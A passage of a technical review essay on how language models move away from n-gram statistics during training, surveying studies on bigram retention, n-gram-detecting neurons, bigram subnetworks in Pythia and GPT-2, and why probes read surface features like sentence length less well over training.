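A perfect predictor matches the bigram table only if the tokens before the last one don't help predict the next. In real languages they do help, so a model that comes close to the table early in training has to move away from it again as it approaches perfect prediction. This divergence rises because the model uses earlier tokens, not because it has forgotten the bigram statistics.

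The identity holds only when the predictor's distribution is the true one. Several published curves use the table as the true distribution instead, so a few very confident predictions can raise the average considerably. A moderate gain in information can therefore produce a steep rise in such a curve.

### A test for retention

In the "bat" example, the perfect predictor's average probability for "flew" is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which is the table's value. A perfect predictor's average always matches the table, because the table is defined as the average of the true probabilities over contexts.

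This suggests a test that doesn't penalize a model for using context. One could run a checkpoint on several thousand passages of ordinary text that end in "bat", average the predicted distributions, and compare the average with the bigram table's row for "bat". Repeating this for many last tokens at every checkpoint would give a curve of how well the model retains the bigram statistics, to compare with the usual curve of bigram fit.

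The two curves could move in opposite directions. If a model gives "flew" a 90% probability in the cave passages but 30% in the baseball passages, its average divergence from the table is 0.325 bits, so it fits the table better than the perfect predictor does. But its average probability for "flew" is 60% instead of 50%, so it has the pair statistics wrong.

If a model passes the test, its average divergence from the table (taking the model's prediction as the true distribution) equals the table's entropy minus the average entropy of the model's predictions. As the predictions become more definite, the divergence therefore grows by exactly as much as their average entropy falls.

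Training also pushes a model's average prediction for each pair of tokens towards the table's value. In the earlier calculation with one adjustable score per pair, the gradient on a pair's score reaches zero when the two are equal, however much context the model uses. Gradient descent therefore keeps correcting the pair statistics long after individual predictions have stopped resembling the table. Real networks don't have a separate score for every pair, so correcting one pair can disturb others, and small networks have to make more of these compromises.

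Passing the test wouldn't show that the model contains anything like a table, because a model that had memorised the right prediction for every context separately would also pass. A model that confused the two settings and gave "flew" 10% in caves and 90% in baseball would pass too, though its loss would be 3 bits. The test result should therefore be read together with the model's loss on ordinary text.

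The test also needs a lot of text. In the example, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, so their average over 100 passages has a standard error of 0.04, and reducing that to 0.004 takes 10,000 passages. The passages must come from the same mix of sources as the training data, because different words follow "the" in subtitles and in medical abstracts. None of the studies described here ran the test, although the Pythia checkpoints and training text make it feasible.

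### Why sampled text gets harder

Loss on bigram-sampled text can also rise even if the model retains the bigram statistics. Words about caves and baseball still appear before "bat" in such text, but the next word is "flew" half the time regardless of them. A model that uses those earlier words to predict the next one will often assign high probability to the wrong word, which raises its loss.

The table below compares three models, assuming that the two settings are equally common in both kinds of text. Losses are in bits per prediction.

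| Probability of "flew" in cave and baseball passages | Average | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on bigram-sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (the bigram table) | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 10% (the perfect predictor) | 50% | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| 90% and 30% | 60% | 0.55 | 1.43 |

The perfect predictor has exactly the right pair statistics and the highest loss on sampled text. The model with the wrong pair statistics has a lower loss because it uses the context less. A rise in this loss, such as the one in the early Pythia checkpoints, therefore can't show whether a model still has the pair statistics.

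This problem doesn't arise at the start of a sampled sequence. When the model has seen only one token, no earlier words can mislead it, and the bigram table is the best available guide to the next token in both sampled and ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues saw a short rise in loss over the first few tokens in later checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. We would expect this if the model still had the bigram statistics and went wrong only as misleading context built up, though this is a small piece of evidence from one model.

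### N-gram rules that change from token to token

If the model hasn't lost its n-gram statistics, its later predictions might still resemble counts from the training text, with the relevant count changing from one token to the next. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested this with 378 rules. Each rule takes up to seven recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed that exact phrase in the training text, and another looks up what followed "the", any word, and then "dog".

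For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's by variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is the same in both directions, and it stays finite when a rule gives some token a probability of zero, whereas KL divergence can be infinite.

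The chosen rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. (The 79% comes from a slightly different distance measure than variational distance, which gives 78%.) On TinyStories, agreement depended heavily on how many tokens the rules could use.

| Tokens of context available to the rules | Agreement with the model's top prediction |
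|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 54.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 7 | 78.0% |

These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. A procedure that always uses the longest recent phrase found in the training text, up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, because the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

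During training, the distance between the model's predictions and the best-fitting rule fell and then rose for rules with four tokens of context or fewer, but kept falling for rules with six and seven. Even as the model moved away from the short rules, the one closest to its prediction predicted the actual next token correctly at least as often as before. Nguyen concludes that the selection of rules keeps improving. On this account, a bigram lookup remains one option among many, and the model gets better at relying on the right tokens.

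The later regression in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* used one fixed formula for all words, and word frequency kept a positive weight until the end of training. Both results fit the idea that models add to simple statistics instead of discarding them. But both rely only on the model's outputs, so they can't show that it computes anything from stored counts.

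### Evidence for real forgetting

Models can also forget in the ordinary sense. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes through the data, long enough for it to overfit, so its loss on the training stories fell while its loss on new stories rose. At each checkpoint, Nguyen also measured the loss when the model could see only the last one to seven tokens.

This is another way to test retention. A model that sees only two tokens can do no better than the trigram table, and no earlier words can mislead it. With two or more tokens visible, the loss eventually rose, on the training stories as well as the new ones. The model had become worse at predicting from short contexts. (The rise that Nguyen reports does not cover the case of a single visible token, which corresponds to the bigram table.)

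The model had been trained on some short inputs. Nguyen cut the training text into blocks without regard to where stories began, so most blocks started mid-story and the model had to predict their first few tokens from short, incomplete contexts.

Nguyen's explanation is that the model uses much of its capacity to memorise whole passages and has less left for the statistics of shorter phrases. But the model had about three parameters for every token in the dataset, so it isn't obvious that it ran out of capacity. Another possibility is that memorised passages produced almost no gradient, so training stopped correcting the predictions from short contexts. In either case, this model saw the same stories ten times and was getting worse at new ones, whereas the Pythia models' loss on ordinary text was still falling when they moved away from the n-gram tables.

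The argument from limited capacity is still reasonable. Later training could overwrite part of a small network's compressed bigram table with something more useful. Belrose and colleagues suspected this when the small models' loss on sampled text rose late in training.

Experiments on artificial data give some reason to doubt that simple statistics are the ones a model loses. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of sequences. In some, the next token depended on the last token, and in others it depended on the last three. A model with six layers and only 30 numbers per token learned the statistics of pairs but lacked the capacity to learn those of runs of four. The larger the share of simple sequences in the training mixture, the harder it was for the models to learn the complex ones, and they tended to fall back on pair statistics. However, the models had to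 estimate these statistics within each sequence, and the finding is about what a small model fails to learn, not what it learns and then loses.

The late rise in the small Pythia models' loss on sampled text could also have happened without forgetting. A small model may keep learning to use context, which makes sampled text harder to predict, without getting better at detecting that the context in sampled text is meaningless. Its loss would then rise even if its average predictions still matched the table. Two measurements on the late checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model could distinguish these explanations: its average prediction over many contexts and its loss when given only one token. If the model had forgotten the pair statistics, both should get worse.

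### Neurons that detect n-grams

Inspecting a trained model can show whether parts of it respond to particular words or phrases and make the words that usually follow more likely. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) searched for such parts in OPT, a family of public models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

The neurons in the study belong to the feed-forward part of each layer, which works on each position separately. Each neuron computes one number from the vector at a position. If that number is above zero, the neuron is active and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the number, to the vector at that position. Multiplying the neuron's fixed vector by the output matrix shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

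Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the times those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually variants of one word. One neuron in the largest model detected "weather" with and without a capital letter, and it raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Another detected forms of "school" and raised the score of "district". Each of these neurons looks like part of one row of a bigram table.

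The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. Most were in the first half of the network, and different layers mostly covered different tokens. Similar neurons detected pairs and triples of tokens. More than 80% of the token detectors also suppressed the token that activated them, so they removed information about the current word while adding information about the next.

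These neurons show that large, fully trained models contain word-pair associations in a fairly direct form. They don't show how accurately the model as a whole has kept its pair statistics, and Voita and colleagues didn't remove the neurons to see whether predictions changed. The study covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the neurons date from the bigram stage or formed later. *Position* points out that this limitation is common, since most studies of such mechanisms examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

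### German trigrams in a small Pythia model

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed a mechanism through training in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They started from a single neuron that is active on German text and directly raises the scores of common German tokens, which amounts to applying German word frequencies. Neurons in later layers continue common German three-token sequences, but in the finished model they do so only when the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call this combination a contextual n-gram.

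To measure how much the model relied on the German neuron, they disabled it by fixing its value at its average on English text and recorded the increase in loss. The model learned almost all of the 189 German trigrams they tracked at around checkpoint 10 (in their numbering), and its loss on them improved only slightly after that. The German neuron formed at about the same time, but disabling it had a negligible effect on the trigram loss until about checkpoint 30. The effect then grew steadily, and by the end of training, disabling the neuron more than doubled that loss.

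The model therefore kept the trigrams throughout, but it changed its early mechanism for continuing them rather than leaving it untouched and adding another. At first it could continue them regardless of the German neuron's activity, but later it largely depended on that neuron to do so.

It's unclear why the change happened, since it didn't improve the model's predictions of these trigrams. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the change reduces interference. A small network has to store many n-grams in overlapping sets of neurons, so unrelated text can partly activate the wrong n-gram. Requiring a signal that the text is German would prevent some of these mistakes.

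The team chose trigrams that depended strongly on the German neuron in the finished model, so their late dependence is partly a result of how they were selected. Other n-grams may have stayed independent of context. But the selection doesn't explain why these trigrams didn't depend on the neuron earlier in training.

Some early structure did disappear. At some point in training, 229 neurons could distinguish German from English well on their own, but most of them soon stopped doing so. Disabling most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss at any of the checkpoints tested, so the model lost little when they stopped.

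### Subnetworks that reproduce the bigram table

Chang and Bergen (*Bigram Subnetworks*, 2025) searched the whole network for bigram statistics instead of looking at individual neurons. They asked whether a trained model contains a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions when every other weight is set to zero.

To find such a set, they froze the model's weights and multiplied each one by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask value. They then trained only the mask values, with a loss that combined the cross-entropy between the bigram table and the masked model's predictions with a penalty on the size of the mask values. They gradually forced each mask value towards 0 or 1. The weights with a mask value of 1 form the bigram subnetwork. They kept the embedding and output matrices in place throughout, and these don't count towards the subnetwork's size.

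The search succeeded in all the Pythia and GPT-2 models tested, up to about a billion parameters. In each model, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with the bigram table's at 0.96 or higher, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model, and much smaller subnetworks came close. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those available, reached a correlation of 0.959.

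Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of this model. The subnetworks matched the bigram table best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's bigram fit peaked. So the model seems to have kept learning pair statistics while its predictions were moving away from the table. We would expect this from the gradient calculation, since pair statistics remain useful after the model begins to use more context.

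After step 4,000, the search needed more weights to match the table equally well. With 500,000 weights, it reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. The subnetworks also spread out. Most of their weights were in feed-forward parts throughout training, with the largest share in the first layer, but by the end 17.9% were in attention. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly adapts these weights to more nuanced predictions, which makes the pair statistics harder to extract. The German trigrams changed in a similar way.

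Chang and Bergen then removed the bigram subnetwork from the full model by setting its weights to zero. The loss on ordinary text rose sharply, and the model produced only repetitions of a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. They also searched for small subnetworks that imitate the full model instead of the bigram table. Removing one of these did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the subnetwork that imitates the full model contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. When they allowed it very few weights, its predictions were closer to the bigram table's than to the full model's.

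That last result suggests that pair statistics allow reasonable predictions with the fewest weights. It is also evidence against the idea that a model short of capacity would give up its pair statistics first.

Bigram subnetworks also reproduce some of the full model's internal processing. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from the vectors after each layer to the input embeddings and to the vectors after the last layer, and measured how far each map rotates a vector. In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the first layer moved the vectors 56 degrees away from the current token's embedding and reduced their angle to the final vector, which determines the next token, from 70 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks showed the same shift in the first layer, and random subnetworks of the same size showed much less of it.

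### What the subnetworks can't show

The search is so flexible that it might find a bigram table in almost any network. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it selects which of 805 million weights to keep, and it is trained on the bigram table itself. Chang and Bergen tested this possibility by running the search on networks with random weights, with no limit on subnetwork size. The figures below are correlations with the bigram table's surprisals for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia design.

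| Where the search looked | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 0.987 |
| Random weights, with trained embedding and output matrices | 0.986 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.896 |
| Trained embedding and output matrices only, with all other weights removed | 0.628 |

The search did as well on random layer weights as on trained ones when the embedding and output matrices were trained. Finding a bigram subnetwork therefore doesn't show that the trained layers store pair statistics. Much of the necessary information must be in the embedding and output matrices, and the search can build the rest of the mapping from any weights between them. Similarly, the small decline late in training could reflect changes in those two matrices as well as in the layers.

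The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because an arbitrary set of weights would not be so important to the trained model. But it shows only that the model depends on these weights, not that it uses them for pair statistics. If the subnetwork only supplied bigram predictions, the model should still be able to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text without it. Instead, the model repeated a single token, so the weights probably do much more. The random weights removed for comparison also matched the subnetwork only in number and location, not in size. The search may favour large weights, and removing those would do more damage whatever their function.

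Chang and Bergen show that the information needed for bigram predictions is easy to recover from a trained model, and that the model depends on many of the weights involved in those predictions. They don't claim that the model makes a hidden bigram prediction in an early layer and then refines it. They note that the available tools for reading such intermediate predictions are either unreliable in early layers or powerful enough to find a bigram prediction in the input embeddings alone.

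### Whether larger models retain more

Belrose and colleagues suggest that larger models retain low-order statistics better, because loss on text sampled from an n-gram table clearly rose late in training for the smaller Pythia models but not for the larger ones. Michaelov and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the predictions of larger models correlate less with those of low-order n-gram models by the end of training. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different kinds of text.

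A model can be further from the table on ordinary text and still do better on sampled text. In the "bat" example, suppose that in ordinary text a large model gives "flew" 95% in cave passages and 5% in baseball passages, while a small model gives it 80% and 20%. In sampled text, the large model detects that neighbouring words don't fit together and moves to 60% and 40%, while the small model doesn't detect this and stays at 80% and 20%. On ordinary text, the large model's average divergence from the table is 0.71 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for the small model. On sampled text, the large model has the lower loss, at 1.03 bits compared with 1.32 bits.

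Both models give "flew" an average probability of 50% on ordinary text, so they have retained the pair statistics equally well. Neither the correlation on ordinary text nor the loss on sampled text measures retention. The correlation falls as a model uses more context, and the loss depends heavily on how well a model detects that the context is useless. Larger Pythia models may detect this better, but that is a conjecture, because Belrose and colleagues looked for in-context learning on sampled text only in the largest one.

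Chang and Bergen's correlations with the bigram table show a similar split within the same models.

| Pythia model | Full model | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| 160 million | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| 410 million | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| 1 billion | 0.632 | 0.987 |

As size increases, the full model's predictions resemble the table less, while the best subnetwork's resemble it more. The subnetwork trend may not support Belrose and colleagues, because the search doesn't measure only what a model has stored. It also does better on larger networks with entirely random weights, reaching 0.787 with the 160-million-parameter design and 0.896 with the 1-billion-parameter one. A larger network gives the search more weights to choose from, which could explain the whole trend.

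The evidence from the OPT models doesn't settle the question either. The larger models have more neurons dedicated to single tokens, pairs and triples, but a small model could store the same associations in neurons that it also uses for other things, and a search for dedicated neurons would miss them.

The two findings therefore do not conflict, but it is still unclear which models retain more of the statistics. Averaging each model's predictions over contexts that end in the same token would allow a direct comparison of the 14-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, which were trained on the same text and have checkpoints at the same training steps.

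## Whether it explains why probes read surface features less well later

A model's move away from n-gram tables might also explain why, in at least one kind of network, probes read sentence length less accurately as training goes on.

1. Early in training, a model's predictions depend on surface features of the text.
2. Later, they depend on those features less.
3. The model's activations (the vectors inside it) therefore come to encode the features in a less accessible form.
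4. Probe accuracy on those features falls.

None of the studies described here measured both n-gram fit and how well probes could read surface features on the same checkpoints, so the evidence for the whole chain of claims is indirect. We can still check each claim separately and work out what else should be true if they all hold.

### What an n-gram prediction needs

A model can match the unigram table without using any feature of the context, and it can match the bigram table using only the current token. Capitalisation and word length are properties of that token, so they matter only to the extent that they affect which token comes next. Neither table depends on sentence length.

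A model can match a bigram table without keeping every token distinct. In the ten-word corpus "the cat saw the dog and the dog ran off", the next word after both "saw" and "and" is always "the", so a perfect bigram predictor could give both words the same vector in its last layer. In ordinary text, similar words follow "The" and "the", so even when bigram fit is at its best, preserving the capital letter in the last layer does little to improve the model's predictions.

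Early predictions therefore depend on the current token and partly on its capitalisation and length, but not on sentence length.

### Whether later predictions depend less on the current token

A worse bigram fit shows that a model's predictions no longer depend on the current token alone, but they may still depend on that token as much as before, or more.

In the earlier example, "flew" follows "bat" 90% of the time in passages about caves and 10% of the time in passages about baseball. Suppose "ball" has the opposite pattern, 10% in cave passages and 90% in baseball passages. The bigram table pools the passages and gives "flew" 50% after either word. A model that matches the table doesn't need to distinguish "bat" from "ball" to predict "flew". A perfect predictor does, so it depends more on the current token even though it fits the table less well.

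Few pairs of words are this extreme. But Chang and Bergen could still recover bigram predictions from fully trained Pythia models, which also suggests that the current token remains important. This claim is probably the weakest in the argument.

### How a feature becomes harder to read

Even if a model relied less on a feature, the training objective has no term that removes unused information. The token's embedding stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. Many of the token detectors in OPT seem to do this.

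Adding information about the context can also make the token harder to read. Suppose a model stores "bat" as +1 and "ball" as −1, and the context adds a random amount between −2 and +2 to the same number. After "bat", the total lies between −1 and +3 and is negative a quarter of the time, so a probe that uses the sign is 75% accurate. If a second number in the vector stores only the amount the context added, a linear probe can subtract it and get every case right.

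A network with many numbers per token could therefore learn to use context without making the current token harder for a probe to read. We should expect probe accuracy to fall more in small models, which have fewer numbers per token.

Whether a probe detects the change depends on which layers it reads. Most studies that probe models across training use a learned mix of all layers. Suppose probe accuracy on the last layer falls from 95% to 60% while accuracy on the second layer stays at 95%. A probe on the mix can give nearly all its weight to the second layer and still score about 95%.

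### Predictions for each feature

The table gives the predictions that follow if n-gram fit does drive decodability. They are a derivation from the argument above, not published results.

| Feature | When decodability should peak | Where the peak should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the current token | near the best bigram fit | late layers; early layers should stay high |
| Capitalisation and length of the current word | near the best bigram fit, but with a smaller peak | late layers |
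| Identity of the previous token | near the best trigram fit, after the bigram peak | layers after the first attention layer |
| Length of the sentence | no peak predicted | none |

Probe accuracy should not peak for any feature of the context when the model best fits unigram statistics. Probes can score well even on an untrained network, so accuracy may start high and then drop before peaking near the best bigram fit. This makes accuracy at step 0 an important baseline.

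### Sentence length and word content

The clearest decline in how well probes read a surface feature comes from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. They studied sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The encoder they followed through training was an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and, for each number in the vector, keeps the largest value from any word position.

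They trained copies of this encoder to translate English into French, German or Finnish, or to predict the next sentence in a book. After each pass through the training data, they probed the encoder's vectors with small neural networks. One probe sorted sentences of 5 to 28 words into six groups by length. Another identified which of 1,000 moderately common words a sentence contained.

Probe accuracy on sentence length fell during training, though only a plot shows by how much. Conneau and colleagues suggest that a model tends to lose information about superficial features like length as it captures deeper properties of language. But accuracy on word content, which is also a surface feature, kept rising.

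They also published probe accuracies for encoders with different training objectives, including one that had to reproduce its input sentence.

| Training objective | Sentence length | Word content |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 73.3% | 88.8% |
| Translation into French | 80.1% | 58.3% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 66.0% | 35.7% |
| Reproducing the same sentence | 99.1% | 17.5% |

The translation encoder started well above its final 58.3% accuracy on word content, if the untrained encoder is a fair guide to its starting point. Accuracy rose from one pass to the next, so it was below 58.3% after the first pass. Most of the loss therefore happened before the first measurement. Measurements that begin after one pass can miss the main change and show only the recovery.

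Even after the decline, probes read sentence length better from the translation encoder than from the untrained one. The training objective also makes a large difference. An encoder trained to reproduce its input has to help the decoder stop at the right word, and probes can read length from its vectors almost perfectly.

These results can't directly test the n-gram explanation, because the encoder summarises a complete sentence instead of predicting the next token and so has no n-gram fit to measure. The feature that declined is also the one that n-gram tables don't use.

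A classifier can predict sentence length from a system's vectors even when no part of the system uses length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), classifiers did this with 82% to 87% accuracy from LSTM vectors and 45% to 65% from simple averages of word vectors, against a baseline of 20%. The result for averages is surprising because averaging divides by the number of words, which would seem to remove information about length.

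A likely reason is that word vectors cancel out more when more of them are averaged. If every word vector had a length of 1 and a random direction, an average of 5 would typically have a length of about 0.45, and an average of 28 about 0.19. A linear probe can't calculate a vector's length, but a more flexible classifier can.

An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens, which also produces averages. Its vectors could therefore reveal how many tokens came before. If so, probes would read sentence length less well as attention becomes more selective. This conjecture could explain the decline in language models without any connection to n-gram fit.

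### Large changes in vectors with little change in accuracy

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, studied a two-layer LSTM trained to predict the next word, with 50 passes over about 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. They probed each layer for parts of speech, semantic categories and the topic of the article.

They also trained separate LSTMs to predict these labels and used SVCCA to compare their vectors with the language model's. SVCCA first reduces each set of vectors to the directions that contain 99% of its variance, then finds weighted sums of one set that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other. A high score means the two networks represent the same words in similar ways.

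Probe accuracy stayed roughly constant throughout training, but similarity to the label-predicting networks changed a lot. This similarity declined over time in the embedding layer. In the first recurrent layer, it fell early for every kind of label, and then the layer began to converge on a structure shared with those networks.

Saphra and Lopez suggest that all language networks first learn the same easy properties of words, and that the language model gradually replaces these with representations more useful for its own task. Of the interpretations in these studies, this is the closest to the proposed explanation, but the replacement did not make the labels harder for probes to read.

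A probe needs only a few directions in which the labels differ, while SVCCA compares most of what the vectors contain. If a network keeps those directions and changes the rest, SVCCA similarity falls while the probe stays as accurate. Saphra and Lopez instead conclude that probes are too insensitive to show how representations develop. A probe can score well by memorising the most common label for each word, whatever else the network has learned.

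Saphra and Lopez's results for topic fit the n-gram account better. Topic depends on words spread over a whole passage, so topic information does little to help a model that relies on nearby words. Early in training, the language model was less similar to the network trained on real topics than to one trained on shuffled topic labels. Its similarity to the real-topic network then rose. They infer that the language model at first discarded the context needed to identify a topic, then gradually kept more of it.

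The timing is difficult to connect to n-gram stages. Saphra and Lopez first measured their LSTM after one pass through the training data, which took about 162,000 steps of 40 sequences of 35 tokens, or about 227 million tokens. In the GPT-2 runs that Chang and colleagues studied, unigram fit peaked after about 33 million tokens. The LSTM had probably passed its own unigram peak, and perhaps its bigram peak, before the first measurement.

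### Probes on transformer checkpoints

Most probe studies of transformers look at linguistic labels instead of surface features. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, for a million steps. They used linear probes to read parts of speech, named entities and grammatical links between words. On average, the probes made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of training, and the paper reports no later decline.

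Some abilities did get worse. In one test, the model had to choose from options such as "never", "sometimes" and "always" to say whether a chicken has horns. Performance on this kind of question kept falling overall from the start of training. But this test uses the model's own predictions, not a trained probe, so it doesn't show that information became less decodable.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) examined BERT over two million training steps with five sets of random starting weights. The earliest public checkpoint after training began was from step 20,000, when scores on many tasks had nearly stopped improving, so they trained new copies from the same starting weights and saved 29 checkpoints before that step.

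Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probe scores on most of their nine tasks rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then more slowly. They do not report a general decline. Even untrained networks scored above 60% on identifying parts of speech and on finding words that refer to the same thing, probably because the probes memorised the random vector for each word.

The information also moved between layers. Each probe learned how much weight to give each layer, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could calculate the average depth of the information it used. Between steps 100 and 1,000, this depth was in the lower half of the network for all nine tasks. It then moved towards the higher layers until about step 10,000.

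Over the next several hundred thousand steps, information about grammar settled in the middle layers, while information about topic moved to lower layers and information about sentiment moved to higher ones. A probe fixed to an upper layer could therefore read topic less well at a later checkpoint, even if the network as a whole encoded it just as well.

Van der Wal and colleagues used a similar method on their Pythia runs, which go up to 410 million parameters. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. After that, most scores remained stable in the larger models but were less stable in the smaller models, and the 14-million-parameter model got worse on some measures.

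Benchmark accuracy followed a similar pattern, dropping between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size except the largest, especially in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to saturation, which they describe as a mismatch between the small number of dimensions in a model's vectors and the complexity of the output matrix. They did not probe for capitalisation, word length or sentence length.

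| Study | Layers the probe reads | Property | Change late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | one vector for the whole sentence | sentence length | falls; size shown only in a plot |
| Conneau and colleagues | one vector for the whole sentence | word content | keeps rising |
| Saphra and Lopez | each layer separately | parts of speech, semantic categories, topic | roughly constant |
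| Liu and colleagues | learned mix of all layers | parts of speech, named entities, grammatical links | no decline reported |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | learned mix of all layers | nine tasks in grammar, meaning and reasoning | slow growth on most tasks |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | learned mix of all layers | seven tasks in grammar and meaning | mostly stable; some decline in the smallest model |

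The transformer studies therefore don't establish that token identity, capitalisation or sentence length becomes harder to read from the late layers of a language model, which is the decline the chain is meant to explain.

### Following features without labels

Sparse dictionaries could provide another kind of evidence. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, fitted so that a few of them add up to approximately any given activation. Researchers find the directions without labels, then look at the text to see what each one responds to. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to several networks, or several checkpoints, at once. If an entry in that dictionary responds to capitalised words, researchers can compare its strength at an early and a late checkpoint.

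*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this approach to compare two or three checkpoints at a time, with 16,384 entries in each dictionary. One comparison uses checkpoints after about 128 million and 1 billion tokens, a range that includes the token counts at which the Pythia models best fit n-gram-sampled text.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits dictionaries to the output matrices of Pythia and OLMo models, including dictionaries that span several checkpoints. An output matrix turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next token, so changes in the matrix are relevant to what information the model uses to predict, but they don't show what information the earlier layers still contain.

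A dictionary entry can also weaken while probes can still decode the information equally well, if other entries come to represent it. *Position* also points out that dictionaries trained from different random starting weights can contain different features. A researcher would therefore need to fit the dictionary several times and check the result with ordinary probes.

### Comparing the timing in Pythia

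In the Pythia models, the first rise in loss on unigram and bigram text ends at about step 1,024, 0.7% of the way through training. On ordinary text, the 1-billion-parameter model's correlation with the bigram table peaks before about step 2,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues report that scores for linguistic properties only begin to improve at around step 1,000. The late decline in small models comes after step 10,000, at least ten times as far into training as the end of the first rise in loss, so it can't be a direct effect of that rise.

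The drop in how well probes read surface features could still be a delayed effect, because a model can change how it makes a prediction long after it has learned to make it. For example, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model's predictions of German trigrams came to depend on the German neuron well after the model had learned to make them.

N-gram fit on ordinary text also changes slowly for much of training, so decodability could decline slowly alongside it. But bigram fit falls fastest soon after its peak, so late-layer decodability of the current token should also fall fastest then. A probe curve that stays flat until step 10,000 and then drops would not match this prediction.

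The early Pythia checkpoints may also be too far apart to show which change came first. If token identity became harder to read somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000, we couldn't tell whether this happened before or after the loss on sampled text stopped rising.

### Other possible causes

Late layers may specialise in the training objective and drop whatever doesn't help with it, including features that n-gram tables never used. The probe accuracies of Conneau and colleagues' encoders differ widely, which is consistent with this. If specialisation is the cause, probe accuracy for sentence length should fall along with accuracy for token identity in the late layers, and changing the objective should change which features become harder to read.

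The information may also remain in a form that the probe can't read. In Conneau and colleagues' sentence-copying encoder, the vector has to contain the information the decoder needs to choose its words, yet the probe identified the right word only 17.5% of the time. They suggest that the encoder stores this information in a complex way. If such storage explains the later decline, a more flexible probe with enough labelled examples should recover the lost accuracy.

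Learning-rate decay could also explain the decline. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between the directions that successive probes used, and found that it roughly followed the learning rate, peaking at around step 2,000, when the warm-up ended. In BERT, however, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that these angles did not strictly follow the learning rate. Training copies of a model with different schedules would help test this explanation, because a decline caused by the schedule should change with the schedule even when n-gram fit doesn't.

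In small models, changes in the output matrix may explain why probes read surface features less well later in training. Elgaar and Amiri tracked how evenly the matrix's strength was spread across directions in Pythia models trained on text in different orders. With random order, this measure rose sharply late in training in models of up to 160 million parameters, which they interpret as a sign of saturation. Sorting the text by linguistic properties made the rise smaller. If saturation also lowers probe accuracy, that accuracy should decline less late in training in the sorted runs. The comparison would need the same test text for every run, because sorting also changes which kinds of text the model sees last.

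### Measuring both on the same checkpoints

Much of the material for a joint test already exists. Belrose and colleagues measured the Pythia models' loss on text sampled from n-gram models, and van der Wal and colleagues probed several of the same models. The test still needs probes for surface features in each layer and more closely spaced early checkpoints. New runs of a small model, saved every 20 steps up to step 2,000, would fill these gaps with little compute.

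At each checkpoint, researchers would measure n-gram fit using the model's loss on bigram-sampled text and the KL divergence of its predictions from the bigram table on ordinary text. They could also test whether the model retains the bigram statistics by comparing its average prediction after each token with the table.

The probes would cover the features in the table of predictions. In place of sentence length, they would predict the number of tokens since the sentence began, because a left-to-right model has no access to later tokens. Each layer needs its own linear probe, plus a more flexible one to check for information that a linear probe would miss.

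Control tasks show how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In a typical control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, such as "red" or "blue", and train a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by recognising individual words, so the task also tests for token identity. If a probe does as well on random labels as on capitalisation, the network may not represent capitalisation as a general property.

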